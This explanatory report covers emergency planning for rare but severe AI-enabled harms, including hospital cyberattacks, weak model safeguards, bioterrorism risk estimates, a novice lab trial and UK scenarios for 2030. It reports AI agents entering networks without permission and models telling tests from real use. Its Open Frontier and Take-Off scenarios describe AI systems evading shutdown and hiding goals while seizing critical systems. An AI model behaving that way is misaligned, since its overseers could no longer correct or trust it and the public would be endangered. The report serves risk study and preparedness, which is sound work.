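# Planning for rare but severe AI-enabled harms: resilience, response and recovery

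## What planners are preparing for, and the terms they use

Planning for rare but severe AI-enabled harms is a branch of emergency planning. It covers events that are unlikely in any given year but would cause national or global damage, and that AI could make more likely, larger or faster. The usual examples are an epidemic engineered with the help of an AI model, a cyberattack that stops essential services across a country, and AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Much of the method comes from older work on floods, pandemics and blackouts.

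Preparing for a rare but severe harm means spending money in advance on an event that may never happen and about which there is little evidence. Vaccines ordered early may expire unused, but a government that waits until people are dying has ordered them late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 independent experts, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave a society open to serious harm.

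*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That absence is some evidence, but it is weak, because an event with a steady 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years. AI capabilities are also changing quickly, so the past decade is a poor guide to the next one.

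By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had entered real organisations' computer systems without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both disclosed. No AI-enabled event was publicly known to have caused deaths on a national or global scale.

AI has reportedly already been used in smaller attacks. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reported a finding by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025. A British public inquiry has since heard of more than 30 cases in which AI assisted mass-casualty attackers, with over 70 deaths in all, according to *Southport Inquiry* by HeadTopics, a news aggregator whose details may be wrong. The larger uncertainty is how many of these attackers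 would have failed without a chatbot, which a list of cases does not show.

### Four terms, and a hospital without computers

Prevention means making the harmful event less likely to start. Response means detecting, confirming and containing the event while it is happening, and protecting people from it. Recovery means restoring essential functions afterwards, in the same or an improved form. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It is a property rather than a phase of work, and planners have to build it before a shock occurs.

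The terms partly overlap, but the label matters little as long as someone puts the measure in place. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors count multi-factor login (which requires a second proof of identity beyond the password) as a resilience measure because it helps a system resist attack, while most emergency planners would call it prevention.

A hospital computer outage shows how the four fit together. On 26 October 2026, intruders disrupted the network of the University of New Mexico's Health Sciences Center, whose hospitals include the state's only Level 1 trauma centre (the highest grade of emergency care for the badly injured).

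Prevention covers measures meant to keep attackers out. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) describes typical measures at a hospital in Ras Al Khaimah, in the United Arab Emirates, including firewalls and multi-factor login for remote and privileged access. Resilience limits the damage if an attacker gets in. The same hospital divides its network into segments so that an intruder cannot move freely between them. It also keeps regular backups, runs recovery drills, and has emergency generators that start automatically.

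In New Mexico, staff detected the breach at around 11:30 a.m., according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). About 40 minutes later, administrators told health workers to shut down and unplug their computers and turn off the Wi-Fi on their mobile devices. The hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled the day's clinic appointments. A phased return began at 2:30 p.m., according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Incident Forces UNM Health to Cancel Surgeries, Divert Ambulance*, and by 10:27 p.m. the centre had announced that all its hospitals were open and that clinics would run normally the next day. Patients whose appointments had been cancelled still needed new ones. An extortion group also claimed, without confirmation from anyone else, to have taken student and employee records. Backups can restore lost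 data but cannot reverse this kind of theft.

Neither publication reports a role for AI in the break-in. The disruption was mild for such an attack because it lasted only hours and because health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe were working and could take patients. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* notes that hospitals' paper procedures were designed for outages of hours, not weeks. The National cites a count by the US Health Management Academy of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, with five outages of more than a month.

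If the same attack had reached every hospital in the region on the same morning, unplugging the computers would still have been right, but the ambulances would have had nowhere to go. A planner for severe harms has to identify measures, such as diverting ambulances, that work well in an ordinary emergency because everyone else is unaffected.

### Three routes to harm

AI can contribute to such a day in three ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but an AI system fails or people act on its mistaken output. In unauthorised action, an AI system does something that its operators did not permit, such as breaking into a network that was not part of its task. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors instead divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. The last category covers slower changes,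 such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, that an emergency plan can do little about.

Much of the preparation serves all three routes, because the route makes no difference to the patient in the ambulance. WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026) reported that when computers went down at more than 12 of the group's hospitals around Boston, staff used paper forms and cared for most patients as usual. The hospital group said the outage was not a cyberattack, but staff could use the same forms during one.

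The route to harm matters more to the people who have to end the event. A human attacker can watch the defence and change tactics, but the police may be able to arrest them. After an accident there is no opponent, and the urgent job is to find the fault. An AI system acting without authorisation may still be running, possibly in several places, so responders must locate it and cut off its access.

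Misuse has the longest public record. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports since 2023 of cyberattacks with stated or suspected AI use, 177 from 2026. In most entries, a human did much of the work. That may be changing. Google has described what it considers the likely first fully automated AI cyberattack, in which Russian-speaking hackers set AI agents to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement, according to UA.News' *Google reports likely first fully automated AI cyberattack*, which relays a Politico Europe account.

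Defenders want the same skill, because a model that can find a flaw for an intruder to attack can also find it for the software's maker to repair. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors give the example of Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers look for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Repairs can also help attackers. In the later case, the hackers' agents compared code before and after its makers had patched it. This kind of comparison can reveal a flaw that attackers can still exploit in systems that have not installed the patch.

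Whether attackers or defenders gain depends largely on timing. If defenders get the strongest models first, their head start lasts roughly until comparable models become widely available. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that models anyone can download lag the best models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It also reports that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A head start of a few months helps only if maintainers can fix flaws about as fast as models now find them, and hospitals in particular cannot always stop a machine to update it.

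### Why safeguards inside a model are not enough

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. If these safeguards were sufficient, a handful of companies could do most of the preparing for everyone.

Safeguards on AI models fail too often for planners to rely on them alone. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. The *International AI Safety Report* says that developers have made models harder to trick, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so a developer cannot be sure that good behaviour in testing will continue after release.

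Even a sound safeguard on one model does not prevent the misuse of other models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that some developers release models without safeguards, and that the number of capable developers keeps growing as costs fall. They give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

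Open release makes the problem permanent. A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A person who has them can cheaply retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, hosting sites can remove the file, which stops casual users, but copies already on private machines remain. Özcan and colleagues describe this as having "no undo button". A company that serves a model only through its own computers can at least correct it for everyone at once.

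Some harms would occur even if every model behaved as its developer intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a team to study them. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the example of financial markets, where many AI agents making interconnected decisions could produce a crash or a shortage of ready money, even if each agent acted sensibly on its own terms. It also raises the risk of dependence. If operators of an energy grid come to rely on AI for critical decisions, they may face widespread failure when it goes wrong. Because no developer sees the whole of such an arrangement, none can test it before release.

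Prevention can still work. The *Singapore Consensus* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that part of the problem is developers not using them. But it also concludes that prevention alone is not enough. Its 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, system development and control.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

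Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps that lead to damage: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider impact. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps, by changing what developers build or who can get it. The approach that Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three.

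Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing, personalized emails to a company's staff, hoping that an employee will give him access to its files.

- **Avoid** the harmful use, by making it harder or more costly. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details out of easy reach.
- **Defend** against the initial harm, on the assumption that the emails arrive. Staff training and software that flags suspect messages make it less likely that anyone falls for them.
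- **Remedy** the harm once the criminal is inside, by limiting what follows from it. The company can have planted false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

The scheme matches the planner's four terms only loosely. Avoidance is prevention, and so is much of defence. Remedy covers both response and recovery, and it includes measures, like the false documents, that must be in place long before the break-in. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Most planners would call these measures resilience, but the authors reserve that word for a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing measures, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

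The authors offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure is worth its cost. It fits misuse better than it fits accidents or AI systems acting without permission. The threat of punishment can deter a criminal, but it is no use against an accident, and it is doubtful that it would restrain an AI system. For an AI system acting without permission, avoidance means limiting the accounts, money and machinery it can reach, which the framework includes as an option.

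### How much of this anyone has tested

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Organisations have practised responding to cyberattacks for years and have relatively mature procedures, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Measures that work in one country may work poorly in another because languages, incomes and institutions differ.

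"Untested" here means that there is no evidence the resilience measures hold up when AI has changed the hazard, for instance by letting one group attack many hospitals at once. The report's examples of these measures come from precedents that did not involve AI. Hospitals have restored systems from backups many times, and health agencies have traced contacts and imposed quarantines in real epidemics. Research on disasters and public health also gives some reason to expect the measures to help.

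Such evidence will come slowly. The *Singapore Consensus* observes that building systems to withstand disruption benefits from repeated practice but offers few opportunities for it. Its contributors want governments and companies to learn what they can from the smaller harms already under way. They single out coping with the current wave of AI-enabled cyber threats in the coming months as preparation for the next wave.

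## Estimating the chance and cost of a rare severe harm

Cyberattacks on hospitals are common enough that planners can count last year's and budget for a similar number next year. They can't do this for an epidemic started by a terrorist, because there is no known example of one. Estimates of that risk are based on expert opinion, simple models and one large laboratory trial. This risk is a good test case for estimation because researchers have published both their numbers and much of their reasoning.

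### Expected loss, cumulative risk and heavy tails

The expected loss from a hazard is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. An event with a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, although the actual toll would be zero in nearly every year and 100,000 in a year when it happened. A health ministry can use expected loss to compare such an epidemic with a common disease that kills 1,000 people every year. By this measure, the two are equally bad, which many people would dispute. Hospitals can cope with 1,000 deaths spread over a year far better than with 100,000 at once.

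Small yearly chances add up over a planning period. If the chance of the event in any year is p, the chance of a year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.3% a year, that is about 3% over ten years, and at 1.5% a year, about 14%. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the years are independent. If AI changes the risk from year to year, the planner instead multiplies together each year's chance of passing without the event and subtracts the result from one.

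The average damage is often harder to estimate than the probability. Losses from some hazards have a heavy tail, so the rarest and largest events account for much of the average. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss that counts and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. For example, if m is 10,000 deaths and α is 1.2, values chosen only for illustration, the average epidemic kills 60,000 people. Only 0.4% of epidemics kill more than a million, but those account for 40% of the average.

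Suppose a planner has a record of 20 such epidemics. There is about a 92% chance that none of them killed more than a million people, and in that case the average death toll will typically be near 36,000. The planner will then underestimate the hazard by 40%, even without making a mistake. If the record does include an epidemic that killed more than a million, the average will probably be too high.

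Real epidemics seem to follow this pattern. Righetti (2025), in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on a study by Marani and colleagues which found that epidemics since 1600 follow a Pareto distribution. Most of the sources Righetti compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The average therefore depends heavily on how a planner treats epidemics of a size that almost nobody alive has seen.

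### What experts estimated in 2025

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some particular capability.

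In its summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Some other AI capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The ten-year figures of 3% and 14% worked out above assume that these yearly risks hold for a decade, which is an extrapolation because the participants gave estimates only for 2028.

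They also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models' safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Over ten years, the risks would be roughly 12% and 4%. The lower estimate also assumed that the most capable models would be closed, so that nobody could download them. This differs from present conditions, because open models trail the best ones by only months. The lower estimate also depends on the experts' opinion of how well the safeguards would work, which nobody has measured.

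Most of the experts surveyed were badly wrong about timing, expecting the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a report carried by Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team of virologists on the test. Later models improved further. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in 2026 that the latest ones scored 55% to 61%, while individual experts had averaged 22% on the portions they took.

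There is some reason to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a capability arrives, must think the capability has at most a one-in-five chance of arriving in time. Once it has arrived, that person would have to raise their estimate to 1.5% to be consistent.

A later survey gives a reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the same institute after the o3 result was public. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and explicitly included laboratory accidents. The panels differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the 1.5% partly reflected what experts thought a high test score would mean before they had seen a model achieve one.

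### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

A survey median does not show which assumptions produced it. Righetti instead builds an estimate from parts for one narrow threat, an individual or very small group making a virus to start an epidemic. He leaves out state programmes and weapons that do not spread from person to person.

Righetti's model multiplies six factors. The first is the number of people who have a given level of education and could afford the equipment. The second is the share of these people who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and the third is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as order screening and the police. The fourth is the share who would try in a given year, the fifth is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and the sixth is the average toll of such an epidemic.

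The first four factors differ between groups. Arrows in the table show how Righetti changes them for a scenario in which AI helps effectively with both laboratory work and planning.

| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
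| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26–33% | 26–33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's tables label the figure in the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculations only work if it is the share who get through.

For the PhDs without AI help, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make one attempt roughly every 170 years. Adding the other two groups brings the chance of an attack to about 1% a year. Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and arrives at a yearly risk of 0.15%. The average toll is 2.5 million deaths. Multiplying these central values does not give exactly his results, because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each factor from a range.

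In the AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He puts the cost of the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a value of $8.75 million per life from US government guidance.

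The estimate depends mainly on whether people become more willing to attempt an attack as success becomes easier. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. They stayed below 33,000 when only willingness rose, to one attempt per million people, and passed 100,000 when both rose. Willingness is also one of the factors with the weakest evidence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that few trained biologists want to carry out such an attack, but much weaker evidence about people who have never had the option.

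### Two versions, and the death tolls they imply

This model has two published sets of results. The full report gives the rise from 0.15% to 1.05% (rounded to 1.0% in its abstract) and the 12,000 extra deaths. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages.

The full report is probably the current version, though the evidence is circumstantial. GovAI's profile page, *Luca Righetti*, describes the work using the opening words of the full report's abstract, which differ from those on the web page. Oddly, the web page presents 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, while the full report gives the same figures as its outside reviewers' medians.

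Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the average death toll per epidemic that each version implies. The full report's 12,000 deaths divided by 0.9 percentage points gives about 1.3 million. The web page's 10,000 divided by 0.5 percentage points gives 2 million, if the 10,000 are all additional deaths. The web page thus combines a smaller rise in probability with a deadlier epidemic, so the two versions give similar numbers of extra deaths.

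Neither figure reaches the 2.5 million that Righetti uses as his average toll, because his headline death figures are medians, the middle results of his simulations, and a median gives little weight to the worst cases. For the AI scenario, 90% of his simulated results lie between about 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year. If they follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for such lopsided results, their mean is about four times their median. Expected loss is the mean, so the 14,000 is probably several times too low under Righetti's own assumptions.

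Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own values. Their median results showed yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. These results are close to Righetti's estimate, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, and some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Righetti also co-authored the 2025 survey and used its answers in his model, so agreement between the survey and the model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

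### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Experiments can measure how much AI helps an unskilled person in a laboratory, so at least one of the disputed factors can be tested. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit Active Site, ran the largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Righetti was again a co-author. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

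Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after the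 trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so the null result does not rule one out.

The trial is more informative about Righetti's scenario, which requires AI to raise the share of science graduates who succeed by 10 percentage points. A standard 95% interval calculated from its counts runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the threshold, at least on the trial's tasks, which were simpler than those in the scenario. This is only partly reassuring, because among 20 million graduates, even a rise from 1% to 2% would add 200,000 people who could do the laboratory work.

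### What forecasters expected, and how far they moved

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work, whereas experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon it would do well on a written virology test.

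Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best.

The forecasters revised their estimates only modestly, even though the result surprised most of them. Lack of laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, so a change in it has a smaller effect on the overall risk. Forecasters responded similarly to a hypothetical trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold benefit only slightly more than doubled their median risk estimate, to 0.7%.

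The forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Over ten years, those figures correspond to a 1-in-2,000 chance and a nearly 1-in-10 chance. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing was due to the trial.

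### What older models can show about newer ones

The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026. Whether the result still applies depends largely on why the novices failed. Newer models could make a large difference if the older ones gave bad advice, but would make little difference if the novices lacked hands-on skill that people cannot learn from text.

Hong and colleagues found some support for both explanations. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. This fits the idea that laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. But on the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

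Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' transcripts for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate, so at least one reason for the null result is weakening. However, the reanalysis included no new laboratory work, so it does not show whether more accurate advice would help novices complete experiments.

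Mak and several SecureBio colleagues doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend on personal instruction. But only 6.6% of that group finished all three core tasks, so basic skills were not enough for most of them to complete the whole sequence.

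The evidence that AI helps is stronger for work on a computer than for physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. A planner should not apply that multiple to physical work, because the only large trial there found no effect close to that size.

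Developers' own tests do not yet settle whether AI models give novices material help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the developer Reflection gave 20 participants five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with help from either its Beam model or another company's Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the result does not support this, because both models could have helped equally and 20 people are too few to rule out a meaningful difference between them. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

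The 2025 trial is good evidence that models' high scores on written tests did not translate into laboratory success for novices at the time. It puts a rough upper limit of about 2.6 times on the average benefit from those models. That limit does not apply to the models of late 2026, or to trained biologists, who were not in the trial and may be better at spotting a wrong answer. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find 7% success with AI, but they made that forecast before the transcript analysis appeared, and experts in this field have underestimated the speed of AI progress before.

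### False precision, and the estimate already in the budget

Critics can fairly ask whether numbers like these mean anything. Forecasters of ordinary events can learn from their errors, but it would take centuries of observation to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.15% from one of 0.1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyber risk, where experts have decades of incident records, with sophisticated biological attacks, where the record of attempts is effectively empty. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also left open how to check expert estimates against reality.

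Some published estimates are given to two decimal places, which makes no sense when even their rough size is disputed. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which turns a model's answers into casualty estimates, gives one threat a figure of 568.17 expected casualties a year. For another threat, it calculates a 1.18% chance of success, while human experts put the chance at 16.5%, fourteen times as high.

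The structure of an estimate can also mislead. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, notes that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of completing them all, and argues that help with a few steps would leave the odds very low. The arithmetic is right, but if AI raised every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 8%. The calculation also assumes one attempt by one person, while a determined attacker can repeat a failed step. It is still useful because it shows that the result depends on whether AI helps with a few steps or most of them, which is an empirical question.

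*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the nuclear industry in using structured expert judgement where data are missing. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, which makes overconfidence easier to see. However, the resulting estimates still cannot be checked against attacks that have not happened.

The main reply to the critics is that planners cannot avoid estimating. Suppose that governments could together halve the risk of a lone-attacker epidemic for $1 billion a year. At $8.75 million per life, the measure would be worth buying if the expected toll without it were above about 230 deaths a year. Governments that can afford the measure and believe it would work, but still turn it down, are acting as if the toll were lower. Their unstated estimate would be at the very bottom of Righetti's range for the risk without AI help, which runs from 146 to 35,000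 deaths a year. They may be right, but others cannot question the estimate unless it is written down.

The reply justifies rough estimates with wide ranges, but not figures with decimal places. Planners can use decision rules that need no agreed probabilities, but a range is often enough to decide. If the same measure cost $100 million a year, it would be worth buying at any toll above 23 deaths, and everyone who accepts Righetti's range could agree to buy it without agreeing on where in that range the true figure lies.

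## Building scenarios and testing plans in exercises

To decide what a hospital should do when an epidemic starts, planners need more than an estimate of how many people it might kill. They write scenarios, which are structured accounts of how events might unfold, and check whether their plans would still work in them. They then rehearse some of those plans in exercises.

The method began in military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, wrote scenarios of nuclear war because nobody had data on one. Pierre Wack later developed a version for the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his team asked managers to imagine that oil producers had restricted supply and prices had jumped, as happened in October 1973. According to accounts that come mostly from Shell's planners, this helped the company adjust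 faster than its rivals. Much of the other evidence for scenario planning also consists of company histories.

### Scenario planning step by step

Suppose a hospital group is worried about long computer outages. It could work through the method like this.

1. Set the decision and the horizon. The group has money for one of two projects to run until 2030. It can buy an AI service that watches the network and shuts out intruders, or it can train and equip staff to work on paper for a month. Without a decision in view, scenarios tend to turn into essays about the future in general.
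2. List the driving forces. These might include the skill of attackers, the speed at which suppliers repair software, the hospitals' own use of AI, staff turnover and the budget.
3. Separate the settled from the uncertain. The hospitals will depend on computers in 2030 whatever happens, so that goes into every scenario. Nobody knows whether defenders will keep pace with attackers, and the answer affects the decision, so the scenarios should differ on it. The group can drop anything that would not change its choice.
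4. Build a few consistent futures by combining different outcomes and discarding combinations that contradict themselves.
5. Test each plan against all the futures, including those that its supporters think unlikely.
6. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that one future is becoming more likely than another. The group might count regional outages that last more than a week, and agree in advance on a number that would act as a trigger for more training.

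The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the Office combined outcomes on a larger scale. For a first set of scenarios in 2023, its staff worked with more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, removed combinations that made no sense, and had 13 left. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This kind of vote favours contrast, so a likely but unremarkable future could easily be left out.

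### Five British scenarios for 2030

The Office published a rewritten set of scenarios in June 2026, with help from AISI and the UK's technology department. The new set has six uncertainties, because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them.

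The scores below run from 1 to 5. A high score for security means AI systems stay under control and misuse is limited. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
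| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI keeps improving in all five scenarios. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and good data. AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, but defences generally keep up. Emergency planners can use this scenario to identify spending that would be wasted unless attacks outpaced defences. Slow progress could also make institutions complacent and leave them unprepared for a later breakthrough.

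Open Frontier is a scenario with the same level of AI capability but a much worse outcome. Models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. AI systems can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. A plan that relies on developers' safeguards fails in this scenario because users can remove those safeguards. The scenario is useful partly because its serious harms do not require superhuman AI.

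Augmented Growth is the most beneficial of the five scenarios. AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise most tasks, unemployment stays stable and public services improve, including access to healthcare. The Government Office for Science estimates that in this future the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. Serious incidents still occur, and they are part of the reason allied countries later agree on safety standards. Many workers also depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. This dependence is the hardest test of a hospital's fallback operation, because staff may no longer know how to work without AI.

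In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable and nearly as safe, but two American companies supply the systems most people use. Firms automate quickly, only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and income tax receipts fall. AI is also built into payment systems and other infrastructure, so a successful cyberattack does more damage. Planners can ask how they would cope if one foreign supplier failed or withdrew access, and how they would fund emergency services from a shrinking budget.

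Take-Off is the catastrophic scenario, although it also has the fastest growth and compresses decades of scientific progress into years. The leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training and has gained control of critical systems. Its operators see incidents that look isolated and fixes that appear to work. Responders therefore have to consider what they would do if the tool they used to diagnose an emergency were also its cause.

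Neither of the hospital group's projects is the better choice in all five scenarios. The AI security service does well in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, ties the hospitals to a dominant supplier in Transformation Economy, and may be part of the problem in Take-Off. Paper working would rarely repay its cost in Slow Burn. It is worth much more in Open Frontier, and in Take-Off it at least does not depend on the system that has gone wrong. The group could split the money between the two projects, or use a rule such as minimising regret, which does not require agreement on which future is most likely.

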